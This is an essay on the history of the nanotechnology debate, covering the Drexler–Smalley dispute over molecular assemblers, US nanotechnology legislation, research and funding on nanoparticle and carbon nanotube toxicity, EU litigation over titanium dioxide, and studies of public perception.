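ETC Group's demand for a moratorium on nanomaterials had little to do with grey goo. The group began its account of the risks with nanoparticles, tiny grains of material that companies were already making, and left grey goo until last. Its follow-up, *Size Matters!* (April 2003), based the case for a moratorium on the lack of health and environmental tests, which scientists could do. But the press tended to merge the two subjects. Times Higher Education's *The 'grey-goo' gang takes on humanity's little helpers* covered ETC alongside Joy and Crichton, even though it reported that the group was worried about toxic side effects.

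Much the same happened to Prince Charles. In April 2003 British newspapers reported that he was alarmed about grey goo. He wrote in July 2004 that he had never used the expression and did not believe that tiny robots would devour the planet. He also complained that too little research money went to environmental and social effects. In *Nanotech* (2004), a release that month, ETC said that officials in Europe and North America were openly discussing the health risks of nanoscale materials, in sharp contrast to a year earlier. As a campaigner, ETC had reason to see progress, but if it was right, the year of grey goo headlines had not prevented that discussion.

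Some people who took Drexler's machines seriously opposed the proposed ban. Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a small group that studied the consequences of molecular manufacturing, wanted more research. According to Nanotechnology Now, his centre argued that a global shutdown would drive the work underground and could create a dangerous black market.

Politicians meanwhile became more enthusiastic. Representative Michael Burgess of Texas told the House in November 2003 that "the possibilities are limitless" as the country moved "from an age of miniaturization to an age of self-replication". Nanotechnology products then on sale included sunscreens and stain-resistant trousers. The New Atlantis, which collected such statements, argued that lawmakers believed they were paying for Drexler's version of nanotechnology. A few speeches can't establish what most lawmakers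 believed, but Burgess was evidently promising the self-replication that Joy feared. Sparrow (2007), in *Revolutionary and Familiar, Inevitable and Precarious*, noticed that enthusiasts often called nanotechnology revolutionary in some arguments and familiar in others.

### Fat fingers, sticky fingers and enzymes

Smalley, who had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes (cage-shaped molecules of carbon), supported nanotechnology as a whole and lobbied for the national research programme. But he thought assemblers were impossible, and gave two reasons in his 2001 article.

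In a typical reaction, something like five to fifteen atoms near the reaction site affect the result. Smalley's "fat fingers" objection was that an assembler would need a separate finger to control each of these atoms, and that so many fingers, themselves made of atoms, would not fit into a region about a nanometre across. His "sticky fingers" objection was that the atoms in a fingertip would bond to the atom it carried, so the assembler often could not release that atom in the right place.

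Drexler replied in an open letter in 2003 that he had never proposed such fingers. His assemblers would position reactive molecules, not pick up separate atoms. Bonds already hold a molecule's atoms in place, so a tool needs to hold the molecule only by a convenient part. Enzymes and ribosomes do precise chemistry without a finger for every atom. Drexler had written in 1986 of bringing a small molecule up to a larger one, although he had also described assemblers adding atoms "a few at a time". The slogan "atom by atom", which politicians and officials liked, made Smalley's reading easier to believe.

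*Chemical & Engineering News*, the magazine of the American Chemical Society, printed the letter on 1 December 2003 with three replies. Smalley answered that larger building blocks would make the problem harder, since each one had more atoms to control. He welcomed the comparison with enzymes but wrote that they work in water and so cannot make anything that is unstable in water. Living things do not produce silicon crystals, steel, or most other materials that modern technology depends on. He also asked where a self-copying robot would get its enzymes and how it would detect damaged ones.

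Drexler then explained that he had in mind a desktop-sized factory, with no enzymes or roaming robots, in which conveyors carried parts to machines fixed in place. The machines would use "mechanosynthesis", bringing molecules together mechanically instead of letting them drift together in a liquid. In one proposed step, a tool pushes a reactive piece of carbon into a strained double bond on the workpiece until the two join. The tool then makes a quarter turn to break one of the two bonds still holding the carbon to it, and pulls away to break the other. Because the machines would keep molecules apart until they were meant to meet, Drexler expected few unwanted reactions. He calculated that well-chosen steps could run a million times a second, as reliably as the switches in a computer.

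Smalley objected that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but usually not the desired one, because all the atoms involved have to move in the right way at the same time. He thought mechanosynthesis would work reliably for only "a very, very short list" of products and conditions. Doing better, he argued, would require an enzyme-like tool, which would work only in a liquid.

The fingers argument fails as a general proof of impossibility. In 2000 Saw-Wai Hla and colleagues used the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope, a needle that ends in a single atom or so, to carry out every step of a simple reaction. They stripped iodine atoms from two molecules, moved the remaining fragments together and joined them. In 2003 a team at Osaka University pulled single silicon atoms out of a crystal surface and put others back, using only mechanical force. Neither team needed a separate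 finger for each atom, or any water. Both worked slowly, on carefully prepared surfaces at very low temperatures.

The claim about water was also too strong. Biochemists had shown in the 1980s that many enzymes work in organic solvents with hardly any water. *A Matter of Size* (2006), a review by the US National Research Council, gives further examples of biological molecules working in conditions far from those of a living cell.

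Smalley's point about unwanted reactions is stronger. Drexler answered that whenever a step went wrong, one could choose different molecules or another product, so the issue is how long Smalley's list is, which only experiments can settle. Reliability matters because errors accumulate. If one step in a million fails, a machine that takes a billion steps to build will contain about a thousand faults. If steps failed only as often as the best cells miscopy DNA, about one machine in a hundred would have a fault. Drexler said that his calculations had withstood a decade of scientific scrutiny, but according to Jones, scientists had largely not examined the details.

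Drexler also had not shown how to build the first tool. Engineers can calculate that a diamond gear would be stable without knowing how to make one. Smalley took the lack of a working plan as a tacit admission that the idea could not work. That doesn't follow, because a plan could also be missing if the technology were possible but very difficult. Supporters are still looking for a plan. At a workshop held by the Foresight Institute (2023), which Drexler co-founded, participants compared designs for a "molecular 3D printer" and "molecular legos".

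### "You and people around you have scared our children"

Each man also accused the other of damaging the field. Smalley believed talk of dangers threatened public support for nanotechnology. He had recently spoken to about 700 school students near Houston, hundreds of whom had written essays beforehand. He read the 30 best, and nearly half assumed self-replicating robots were possible. He said most of the writers were deeply worried. "You and people around you have scared our children," he told Drexler.

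Drexler thought false reassurance was the greater danger. If officials calmed people by calling assemblers impossible and were later proved wrong, Smalley's colleagues would face a "destructive backlash". He also complained that the belief that assemblers were impossible had held back American work on molecular manufacturing. In a competitive world, he wrote, failing to develop it "would be equivalent to unilateral disarmament".

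The evidence for either charge is thin. Fewer than 15 essays by children whose schools had asked them to explain why they were "nanogeeks" are weak evidence of public opinion, and Congress was about to raise nanotechnology funding, not cut it. Smalley's own career also counts against his charge. He told Drexler that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had started his journey in nanotechnology, so the book's warnings had not kept him from promoting the field. Drexler's complaint is more plausible, because officials did fund other kinds of research. But they may have done so because they agreed with Smalley's chemistry or preferred projects that could produce results soon.

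### How a magazine made two camps

*Chemical & Engineering News* presented the exchange between Drexler and Smalley as a "Point-Counterpoint" on whether assemblers were physically possible. In *Bounding an emerging technology*, Kaplan and Radin (2011) examined how it came to look like a contest between two sides. They call publications that are close to scientific journals but also address other audiences "para-scientific media." Drexler and Smalley were each using the magazine to influence what would count as nanotechnology. Kaplan and Radin found that staff at the magazine and similar publications were also using the two men. The staff attracted readers by reducing a complex set of uncertainties to two irreconcilable positions.

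The letters support this reading. Both men thought that nanotechnology could bring almost unlimited benefits, and neither defended an assembler with a finger for every atom. A less dramatic article could have examined which reactions a mechanical tool can perform, at what temperature and with how many errors. Neither man mentioned the toxicity of nanoparticles in the exchange. Jones also objects to the popular story of visionaries against cautious scientists. By his account, nanotechnology brought together many older fields, including powder technology, semiconductor physics and surface science. Some already had products, while others had mainly promises. Few researchers in these fields had any stake in whether assemblers were possible.

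Kaplan and Radin also conclude that such media influenced policy and research agendas. But the exchange of December 2003 came too late to affect that year's main decision, the new nanotechnology law. Congress had already settled the wording, and President George W. Bush signed the law two days after the issue date. If the quarrel affected the law, it did so through earlier articles and speeches, or through lobbyists.

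### The self-assembly clause

The *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003) authorised about $3.7 billion for five agencies over four years. An earlier version of the bill would also have required a study of whether molecular manufacturing was technically feasible and, if it was, a timeline and a research agenda. Late in the process, someone changed the subject of the study to "molecular self-assembly".

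In self-assembly, molecules drift about in a liquid and stick together where their shapes and charges match. Molecular manufacturing would instead use machines to position them. When Congress ordered its study of self-assembly, chemists already knew that it worked, which was most of the answer. Drexler had pointed out in 1986 that biologists could take a ribosome apart into more than fifty pieces, and that the pieces would form a working ribosome again in a test tube.

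Drexler's supporters blamed the study's removal on the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade association for companies that made ordinary nanotechnology products. Its president, F. Mark Modzelewski, ridiculed the charge as "an elaborate fantasy" about a "devious cabal". But The New Atlantis reported that another Alliance official had already told a reporter that the group had asked Senator John McCain's staff to remove the study. The magazine was not neutral, since it wanted the study restored, but an Alliance official's admission is better evidence than the president's denial. The admission shows that the Alliance lobbied for the removal, though not that McCain's staff acted for that reason. The magazine inferred that the industry did not want the public to associate it with Drexler, which is likely enough but still a guess.

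Congress kept self-replicating machines in the law's next clause, which ordered a study of responsible development. The study's subjects included such machines and their release into natural environments. So lawmakers asked for advice on controlling replicators but dropped the study that might have shown whether anyone could build them. Here a quarrel over promises and dangers does seem to have displaced a technical question, because an industry was trying to protect its reputation. One study was lost, and there is no sign that this took money from research on existing materials.

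The National Research Council partly reversed the decision. In February 2005 it held a workshop where both critics and supporters of molecular manufacturing spoke. The New Atlantis quoted one reviewer as saying that if the committee did not look into the subject, "we can all go home!" The committee chose to consider systems that could build complex products with molecular precision, as well as self-assembly.

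The National Research Council found in its 2006 report that self-assembly was feasible for materials and moderately complex devices. Self-assembly alone cannot correct errors, so the share of good products falls as the number of parts rises. The committee concluded that the eventual range of reactions, error rates, speed and energy efficiency of molecular manufacturing "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". It compared the existing designs to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 work on rockets, which also described machines that nobody could yet build. It added that most nanoscale scientists and engineers thought it too early to predict what such systems could do.

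The committee recommended funding investigators who could produce experimental demonstrations, and suggested starting with small steps that would be useful in themselves. Believers and sceptics could both have accepted this agenda, because each experiment would have either added to Smalley's list of reliable reactions or shown why the list had to stay short. The report did not give the timeline the original bill had requested, and the committee said nobody could yet identify the best path for research.

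### Manufacturing without free replicators

By then Drexler had revised the part of his proposal that frightened people most. In June 2004 he and Phoenix published "Safe Exponential Manufacturing" in *Nanotechnology*, a journal of the British Institute of Physics. They argued that manufacturers could increase output rapidly without building any machine able to operate and copy itself on its own.

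Factories can double their productive capacity as fast as free replicators can. A small factory makes the parts for a second one, the two make parts for two more, and so on. But each factory stays where its owner puts it, and works only while it receives purified chemicals, power and instructions from outside. It cannot move about, feed on plants or evolve through small mutations. This resembles biological containment in recombinant DNA research, except that scientists had to weaken their bacteria. A factory would depend on outside supplies from the start, because living off the natural environment would require many abilities that are useless in a factory.

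Drexler had already described factories of this kind in a technical book in 1992, so the alarm of 2000 to 2003 concerned a design he had stopped recommending. He told *Nature* in 2004 that he wished he had never used the term "grey goo". Publicity for the paper still relied on the old fear. The Institute of Physics titled its announcement *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), and the Foresight Institute titled its own *Nanotechnology Pioneer Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004).

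Phoenix and Drexler thought that someone could deliberately build a runaway replicator, though with great difficulty and little to gain, and that governments should prohibit anything resembling one. They considered weapons made in nanofactories a more serious problem, because weapons would be easier to make than replicators and armies would be more willing to pay for them.

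## Research on nanoparticle safety from 2004 to today

In July 2004, a month after Drexler and Phoenix published their design for factories that could not spread out of control, a working group of Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering concluded that self-replicating machines were too remote to need regulation. The group worried mainly about loose nanoparticles and carbon nanotubes (sheets of carbon atoms rolled into hollow fibres), which companies were already making and workers could breathe in. It advised factories and laboratories to treat both as hazardous. It also wanted regulators to treat a familiar chemical as a new substance when it came as nanoparticles, and the government to pay for a centre to research their toxicity.

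According to the National Academies' *Responsible Development of Nanotechnology*, the government at first agreed that more research was needed but offered no plan for it. In 2007 the Council for Science and Technology, which advises British ministers, found that Britain had spent only about £600,000 a year on this research.

### Why size and shape matter

Toxicologists usually measure a dose by weight, but a solid particle reacts with the body at its surface. For spheres, the surface area per gram is 6 divided by the product of density and diameter, so particles of the same material that are a tenth as wide have ten times as much surface per gram. A gram of titanium dioxide, the white pigment in paint, has about 5 square metres of surface when its particles are 270 nanometres wide, and about 70 when they are 20 nanometres wide.

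Scientists had thought titanium dioxide fairly harmless. *Pulmonary response to intratracheal instillation of ultrafine versus fine titanium dioxide* describes how Ferin and colleagues changed that view by showing that a very fine powder inflamed rats' lungs more than the same airborne mass of a coarser one. *Surface area of particle administered versus mass in determining the pulmonary toxicity* reports that surface area predicted the inflammation better than mass did. Oberdörster, Oberdörster and Oberdörster (2005) set out a field devoted to the safety of engineered nanomaterials in *Nanotoxicology*. They built on such studies and on research into ultrafine particles, which are equally small but come mostly from burning fuel.

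Small particles can also reach places that larger ones do not. Macrophages, the cells that engulf debris in the lungs, seem to miss many ultrafine particles, which then pass into the surrounding tissue. A Swiss biologist told Kurath and Maasen (*Toxicology as a nanoscience*, 2006) that his group had found particles throughout the lung and in the blood within four hours. Other researchers have traced particles along the olfactory nerves into the brain. The biologist added that nobody knew what they did there.

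Results from rats need careful interpretation, because very large doses of almost any insoluble dust can overwhelm the macrophages. *The potential risks of nanomaterials*, a review for the chemical industry body ECETOC, noted that rats developed lung tumours under such overload. Tumours at these doses may be due more to the amount of dust than to the material.

A fibre's shape also affects how harmful it is. A macrophage cannot close around a fibre that is too long for it, and it releases damaging chemicals as it tries. Researchers call this frustrated phagocytosis. Long fibres also get stuck at small openings in the chest lining that shorter ones drain through. Inflammation there can eventually lead to mesothelioma, the cancer of the lining that made asbestos notorious. *Asbestos, carbon nanotubes and the pleural mesothelium* puts the critical length at 15 to 20 micrometres (thousandths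 of a millimetre).

### Nanotubes and asbestos

In 2004 two American teams, led by Chiu-Wing Lam and David Warheit, put carbon nanotubes into the windpipes of mice and rats. Each team compared the nanotubes with quartz, which damages lungs, and with a fairly harmless dust. The National Academies reported that both teams found toxic effects unlike those of ordinary fine carbon. But it was hard to tell which property of the nanotube samples did the harm, because Lam's team used three products containing different leftover metals and Warheit's nanotube soot was up to 40% amorphous carbon.

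Craig Poland, Ken Donaldson and colleagues designed a more precise test in 2008. According to Jaurand, Renier and Daubriac (2009), in *Mesothelioma*, the team injected 50 micrograms of material into the abdomens of mice, where the lining resembles that of the chest. They tested two samples of long nanotubes, one of short nanotubes and one of tangled nanotubes. For comparison, other mice received carbon black, to show the effect of carbon that was not in fibres, or long or short asbestos, to show how much difference length should make. The team measured inflammation after 24 hours and seven days and examined the diaphragm. Only the long nanotubes and the long asbestos caused inflammation and granulomas, which are clusters of immune cells around material that the body cannot remove.

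Long nanotubes could therefore start the process that leads to mesothelioma. The experiment lasted only a week, which was too short to show that they caused cancer. Because the team injected the nanotubes, it also did not test whether inhaled ones would reach the lining.

The same year, a Japanese team led by Atsuya Takagi reported cancers in mice that had only one working copy of a tumour-suppressing gene. Mesothelioma developed in 14 of 16 mice injected with nanotubes and 14 of 18 injected with asbestos. Critics objected to the dose of three milligrams, 60 times what Poland's team had used. In 2012 Takagi's team tried a thousandth of its original dose, and five of 20 mice still developed mesothelioma.

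Stiffness seems to matter as well as length. *A Review of the Carcinogenic Potential of Thick Rigid and Thin Flexible* (Ahmed, Naiki-Ito and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2011 experiment in which all 43 rats given ten milligrams of one type of stiff nanotube developed mesothelioma, while none of the 15 given a tangled type did. The stiff nanotubes averaged about five micrometres in length, well below the supposed critical length.

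Injection experiments can show that a material is able to cause cancer, but not how much risk it poses to people who breathe it. Kasai, Umeda and colleagues (2016), in *Lung carcinogenicity of inhaled multi-walled carbon nanotube in rats*, came closer to measuring that risk. They had rats inhale one type of stiff nanotube for two years at 0.02, 0.2 or 2 milligrams per cubic metre of air. Lung cancers increased in males at the two higher concentrations and in females at the highest, but no rat developed mesothelioma.

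In 2014, before that study, the World Health Organization's cancer research agency had classed this nanotube as possibly carcinogenic to humans and all other types as unclassifiable. Ahmed and colleagues want the agency to reconsider because thin, flexible nanotubes have since caused cancer in two-year animal studies. If they are right, these nanotubes are dangerous in the lung even though they looked harmless in the abdomen.

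### Counting the money

The argument about funding began before most of these results. US agencies planned to spend $38.5m on environmental, health and safety research in 2006 as part of the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI). The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, which the Wilson Center and the Pew Charitable Trusts set up in 2005, disputed such figures. It also kept a list of consumer products that manufacturers described as using nanotechnology. The list grew from about 300 products in 2006 to over 600 in 2008.

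The project's chief science adviser, Andrew Maynard, had coordinated nanotechnology research at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) and later co-authored Poland's mouse study. In *Nanotechnology*, Maynard (2006) estimated that spending on "highly relevant" risk research was $11m in 2005, about 1% of the NNI's budget, while officials claimed about $40m a year.

The agencies and Maynard counted different things. Agencies reported totals for research whose primary purpose was to understand and address risks. The House Committee on Science's *Research on Environmental and Safety Impacts of Nanotechnology* (2006) pointed out that they applied this definition differently and did not publish the amounts for individual projects. Maynard read the published project descriptions and graded each project's relevance. He graded a study of what nanotubes do to the lungs as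 highly relevant, and a cancer treatment that happened to produce useful data on toxicity as having only "some" relevance.

In his testimony to a House committee, *The National Nanotechnology Initiative Amendments Act of 2008*, Maynard (2008) applied the method to a new official list of 246 projects. He found only 62 highly relevant, worth $13m in 2006, while officials had reported a total of $68m. The list included the National High Magnetic Field Laboratory, whose relevance he graded as marginal. He thought officials were right to list all the projects, but that the total was misleading without a grade and amount for each.

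| Count of US risk research for 2006 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Agencies' plan, published in 2005 | $38.5m |
| Official total published in 2008 | $68m |
| Highly relevant projects on the official list | $13m |
| Highly relevant projects in Maynard's fuller inventory | $20m |
| Highly or substantially relevant projects in the fuller inventory | $38m |

Maynard's best-known comparison, $13m in the United States against $24m in Europe, made the American record look worse than it was. His own inventory included relevant projects that officials had missed, which raised the American figure to $20m. He also had no dollar amounts for more than a dozen of the highly relevant projects on the official list, though some of them may not have received money that year.

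The last row of the table nearly matches the agencies' plan. Maynard's "substantially relevant" category covered research on applications or basic science that was also explicitly relevant to safety. The agencies may have reached their total by including such work, although the similar sums don't prove they counted the same projects.

Maynard asked Congress to reserve at least 10% of the NNI's budget for safety research. Of this, at least $50m a year would go to urgent questions about materials already in use, such as how to measure workers' exposure. He had calculated that sum in 2006 by identifying which studies were needed soonest. The rest would pay for exploratory research that could help with future materials. He did not derive the 10% this way, but a percentage would grow with the programme. The campaign group Environmental Defense had already asked for $100m a year, also about 10%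 of the budget. By Maynard's account, the draft bill included his minimum. The House passed a version of the bill in June 2008, but the Senate never did.

### Why safety research lagged

Kurath and Maasen interviewed 15 leading researchers in Germany, the Netherlands, Switzerland and the United States, and some said toxicologists had found it easier to get grants. A German toxicologist said an application was much more likely to succeed with the word "nano" in it than with "ultrafine". These accounts are evidence against the idea that fear of grey goo crowded out toxicology.

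However, another German toxicologist said the European Union had supported less research on ultrafine particles once "nano" emerged. He estimated that long exposure to high levels of particles in the air affected between 4,000 and 10,000 people a year in Germany. In this case a fashionable technology drew money away from research on a hazard that was already harming people. The loss may have been smaller than this suggests, because some researchers relabelled their ultrafine work as nanoscience.

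Fears of grey goo may even have helped safety research. Kurath and Maasen credit the publicity about Prince Charles with leading to the Royal Society report. The dates fit, since the headlines appeared in April 2003 and the government commissioned the report that June. But the ETC Group had also just published its case about untested nanoparticles, and ministers had recently dealt with the dispute over GM crops, so any of the three could have prompted the report.

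In the United States, Maynard dismissed grey goo as science fiction but cited such fears as a reason to do toxicology research. He warned that without data, promoters would struggle to answer "even the most outlandish statements" about risk. He complained that some people dismissed every concern as the work of "Luddites". His complaint is the best sign that alarm hurt the reputation of safety research, but he did not identify any project that lost funding as a result.

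*Questions for the Record to Dr. Richard A. Denison* (Denison, 2007) gives more evidence that the NNI neglected safety because the government had built it to promote nanotechnology. The 2003 nanotechnology law listed eleven areas of activity, and only a small part of one dealt with health or the environment. Three of the 36 members of the president's council that reviewed the programme had expertise in health or environmental science. Denison, speaking for Environmental Defense, wanted health and environmental scientists to control the risk research, at some distance from "the inevitable boosterism of technologists". His model was Congress's decision in the 1970s to split up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety.

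Denison also accused the council's co-chair, Floyd Kvamme, of telling Congress only about reassuring studies. In response, Denison cited a review in which the "vast majority" of nearly 430 papers had found harmful effects. Those papers were not a fair sample either. As a toxicologist explained to Kurath and Maasen, someone who tests ten substances for five years and finds them all harmless has nothing to publish.

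Denison was an advocate, but anyone could check what the law said and who sat on the council. His explanation also accounts for the low spending in 2005 and 2006, after the grey goo headlines had passed. By then companies wanted more research too. The House Committee on Science found unusual agreement among researchers, businesses and environmental groups that the basic information was missing. Industry feared that real hazards or a public scare could ruin its market, and some firms had apparently stopped using the word "nanotechnology" in product descriptions. Fear of public alarm therefore gave promoters a reason to support a middle-ground agenda.

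### Exposure limits and shared tests

NIOSH, which set up a nanotechnology research centre in 2004, ran more of the highly relevant projects on Maynard's 2008 list than any other agency. Yet nearly 60% of the official request for safety research funding for 2007 was for the National Science Foundation, which mainly funds basic research.

NIOSH used the animal evidence to recommend limits on particles in the air that workers breathe. In 2011 it recommended no more than 2.4 milligrams of fine titanium dioxide per cubic metre, but only 0.3 milligrams of ultrafine, so the limit for the same chemical depended on particle size. In 2013 it recommended a limit of one microgram per cubic metre for carbon nanotubes, which is 1/200 of the lowest concentration that increased cancers in the Japanese inhalation study. Employers have no legal duty to meet NIOSH's limits.

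Testing each material would have been too expensive for any one country. In 2006 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, formed a working party on manufactured nanomaterials. It took over Maynard's inventory of research, and from 2007 its members shared the testing of common materials. They published results for 11 materials in 2015. The working party also adapted standard chemical tests, which were often designed for substances that dissolve.

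The European Union's central research programme spent about $13m on highly relevant projects in 2006, as much as Maynard had found on the American list. The EU's chemicals law, REACH, also made companies responsible for producing safety data. Since 2020 they have had to give separate information about the nanoscale forms of the chemicals they register.

American agencies were slower to agree on a plan. In late 2005 they promised Congress a priorities document by the following spring, but did not publish it until September 2006. They released a fuller strategy in 2011 and updated it in December 2024. The update covers measurement, exposure, human health, environmental hazards, risk assessment and data. According to the National Law Review, the first challenge it lists is to fill the remaining gaps in knowledge about engineered nanomaterials already on the market.

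### The safety share since 2006

Official US spending on nanotechnology safety passed $100m in 2012, more than 5% of the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI) budget. Spending never reached 10% of the budget, and has since fallen by about half. The National Science and Technology Council's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2025 Budget* (2024) provides the figures for 2023, and the NNI's supplement for 2026 provides those from 2024 onwards.

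| Year | Safety category | Whole programme | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 (request) | $44.1m | about $1,300m | 3.5% |
| 2023 | $52.9m | $2,162m | 2.4% |
| 2024 | $53.9m | $2,248m | 2.4% |
| 2025 (estimate) | $49.1m | $2,122m | 2.3% |
| 2026 (request) | $15.5m | $1,449m | 1.1% |

The rows are not strictly comparable. The 2007 category covered only environmental, health and safety research, whereas the current one, "Responsible Development", also includes ethical, legal and social questions. Agencies also decide for themselves what counts as nanotechnology. NASA's total rose from $14m in 2023 to $80m in 2024 after it began to include a directorate it had left out. Counting more research as nanotechnology can lower the safety share without any cut to toxicology, but it cannot explain why spending in the safety category halved after 2012 while the category became broader.

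For 2026 the president asked Congress to cut the whole programme by about a third and the safety category by about two-thirds. The request contained no nanotechnology money for NIOSH, which had received an estimated $8m in 2025. The quarrel over grey goo can hardly explain the cut, since grey goo had been out of the news for two decades. If anything, the history suggests that safety budgets shrink when nobody is alarmed.

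### Titanium dioxide in the European courts

Years of testing did not settle the argument over even a familiar material like titanium dioxide. In 2016 France proposed that the European Union classify it as a cause of cancer when inhaled. An expert committee of the European Chemicals Agency preferred the weaker label of suspected carcinogen. The European Commission adopted that label for certain powders in 2019, and several manufacturers and suppliers sued.

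The committee's assessment depended heavily on a 1995 study in which rats developed lung tumours after breathing very fine titanium dioxide for two years. The committee had to judge whether the dose had overloaded the rats' lungs so badly that the tumours meant little. It estimated the powder's volume from the density of solid titanium dioxide. But fine particles clump together with gaps between them, so the same weight fills more of the lung. If half of each clump were empty space, the true volume would be twice the estimate.

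In November 2022 the EU's General Court annulled the classification, calling the committee's calculation a manifest error. It also held that the label was meant for substances with an intrinsic ability to cause cancer, not a dust that did so only in certain forms and large amounts. France and the Commission appealed, but the Court of Justice upheld the annulment on 1 August 2025. It found that the General Court had gone too far in judging the science itself, but agreed that the committee had not considered everything relevant to the overload.

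The judges did not find that the dust was safe. NIOSH had considered the rat evidence in 2011 and concluded that ultrafine titanium dioxide was a potential cause of cancer at work. The ruling also left in place the EU's separate 2022 ban on titanium dioxide in food. European food safety experts had been unable to rule out that the additive damages DNA, but in 2023 an expert committee of the United Nations' food and health agencies reviewed it and saw no need to limit how much people eat.

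## What scholars concluded from the nanotechnology debate, 2006 to 2012

While toxicologists tested particles, social scientists and philosophers studied the debate about nanotechnology. Mody (2008) wrote in *The larger world of nano* that research on the ethical, legal and social issues barely existed before 2003, but five years later had a journal, a professional society and a presence in many nanotechnology centres. Some of these scholars found that scientists overestimated how frightened the public was. Others accused their colleagues of spending too much time on technologies that might never exist.

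### Scientists' fear of public fear

A folk theory is a general belief that people share and act on without checking it systematically. In *Folk Theories of Nanotechnologists* (2006), Arie Rip examined several that were common among nanotechnologists, officials and commentators. One was that public reaction to a new technology goes from "wow" to "yuck", as people who at first welcomed it turn against it. Nanotechnologists took GM crops as the standard example and wanted nanotechnology to avoid the same reaction.

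Rip thought nanotechnologists had the history of genetic engineering wrong. *Nanophobia-phobia* (2006), a commentary on his paper, notes that genetic engineering had critics from the beginning and that public unease went back to the 1970s. The Cambridge hearings on recombinant DNA support his view. British shoppers did change their minds about GM food, but they did so after the mad cow scandal, and not simply because the novelty had worn off.

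People could find a precedent for almost any forecast. In *Narratives for Nanotech*, Toumey (2005) listed pairs of contradictory lessons about new technologies. In one pair, the media embrace a new technology and exaggerate its promise, but they also denounce it once it disappoints. Each lesson had real examples, so none was much use for prediction. Toumey compared choosing a precedent to myth-making, in which people tell stories about the past to justify their present position.

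The hype cycle, popularised by the consulting firm Gartner, is a more elaborate folk theory. Publicity lifts a technology to a "peak of inflated expectations", and disappointment drops it into a "trough of disillusionment". It then climbs a "slope of enlightenment" to a "plateau of productivity", where it delivers less than its promoters promised. *Quaint folk notions of nanotechnologists*, a post on Richard Jones's blog Soft Machines, reports that Rip considered this a plausible story presented as if it were an empirical finding. To test it, someone would have to choose technologies before knowing how they turned out and count how many followed the curve, because a sample of only successes will always show a recovery. The theory also excuses exaggeration by making it look like a stage that every technology goes through. Yet Rip observed that advocates in Europe made much more modest claims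 than those in the United States, so exaggeration was evidently avoidable.

Rip also coined the term "nanophobia-phobia" for insiders' exaggerated fear that the public is afraid of nanotechnology. His most telling example was insiders' widespread worry that a film of Crichton's novel *Prey* would cause a major backlash.

Promoters' fear of a backlash can link promotion to alarm even when hardly anyone is alarmed. They reassure people in advance or make bigger promises to win them over. Critics suspect a cover-up and warn more loudly, and the promoters conclude that they were right to worry. Smalley's attempt to reassure the public, and Drexler's warning that it would backfire, partly fit this pattern. A count of alarming newspaper articles would miss the start of this cycle, because it begins when promoters only expect alarm.

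Nanophobia-phobia, the fear that the public would come to fear nanotechnology, both hurt and helped safety research. It probably motivated the lobbying against a study of molecular manufacturing and also companies' support for toxicology research.

### What people knew and thought

Surveys support Rip's view that the public was not very frightened. *Current research on public perceptions of nanotechnology* (Besley, 2010) reviewed studies that had tried to reach representative samples. In annual American polls of about 1,000 people, 42% had heard nothing about nanotechnology in 2006 and 2007, 49% in 2008 and 37% in 2009. A European survey in 2004, the year after the headlines about Prince Charles and grey goo, asked whether nanotechnology would improve people's way of life within 20 years. Of those surveyed, 53% said they did not know enough to answer, 29% expected an improvement, 12% expected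 no effect and only 6% expected things to get worse.

Newspapers rarely covered nanotechnology, and when they did, they mostly reported scientific progress. Besley found no evidence that the news media were driving the debate. In surveys, American nanotechnology researchers saw many benefits but were also concerned about health and the environment, perhaps even more than the public was.

Officials could become worried faster than voters. In December 2006 Berkeley, California, became the first government in the United States to regulate nanotechnology. The city's hazardous waste director had never heard of nanotechnology until the University of California proposed a laboratory there, and his questions to the university began with "What the heck is a nanoparticle?" *Affect, Values, and Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, by Kahan, Slovic and colleagues, presented the city's response as an example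 of emotional reasoning. But the rule looks more like an undemanding way to get information than like panic. It required only that facilities report how they would handle, monitor and contain the particles. Officials worried that particles might penetrate the skin and lungs, which toxicologists were also investigating.

Public support could be weak even where alarm was low. *Researching technoscientific concerns in-the-making* (Macnaghten, 2010) describes five groups held in London and Manchester in 2005, each of which met twice for two hours. The participants knew almost nothing about nanotechnology at first. They became enthusiastic about medical uses, then uneasy about unforeseen problems, and finally pessimistic about whether anyone could govern the technology for the common good. In one group, mothers of young children initially liked the idea of more powerful anti-wrinkle creams, but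 one said she would not touch them "with a barge pole" after hearing that nobody was sure how toxic nanoparticles were.

The groups went through something like "wow" and "yuck" in a few hours. However, Macnaghten had deliberately shown them the arguments of both promoters and critics, so the sessions don't show what people would think without hearing those arguments. The mothers also worried about whether a product on sale was safe, which toxicologists could test.

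### An experiment with balanced information

In polls, people who knew more about nanotechnology viewed it more favorably. Many commentators inferred that support would grow as people learned more, an idea known as the familiarity hypothesis. *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2008), by Dan Kahan of Yale Law School and his colleagues, reports an experiment that tested this hypothesis.

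The researchers surveyed about 1,850 Americans online in December 2006. About 1,500 of them read only a two-sentence definition of nanotechnology. In this group, 81% had heard little or nothing about the subject, yet 89% gave an opinion, with 53% saying the benefits outweighed the risks and 36% saying the reverse. People's feelings about nanotechnology predicted their opinion better than anything else the researchers measured. As in earlier polls, people who had heard more about nanotechnology were more likely to approve of it. Among those who had heard a lot, 83% thought the benefits were greater, compared with 47% of those who had heard little or nothing.

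The other 350 or so also read one paragraph on possible benefits, such as stronger materials and better treatments, and one on possible risks, such as harm from inhaled particles and invisible monitoring devices. They were no more favourable than the group without this information, which suggests that information itself did not produce approval. On a four-point scale, where 4 meant that the benefits greatly outweighed the risks, they averaged 2.65, against 2.66 for the group without the information.

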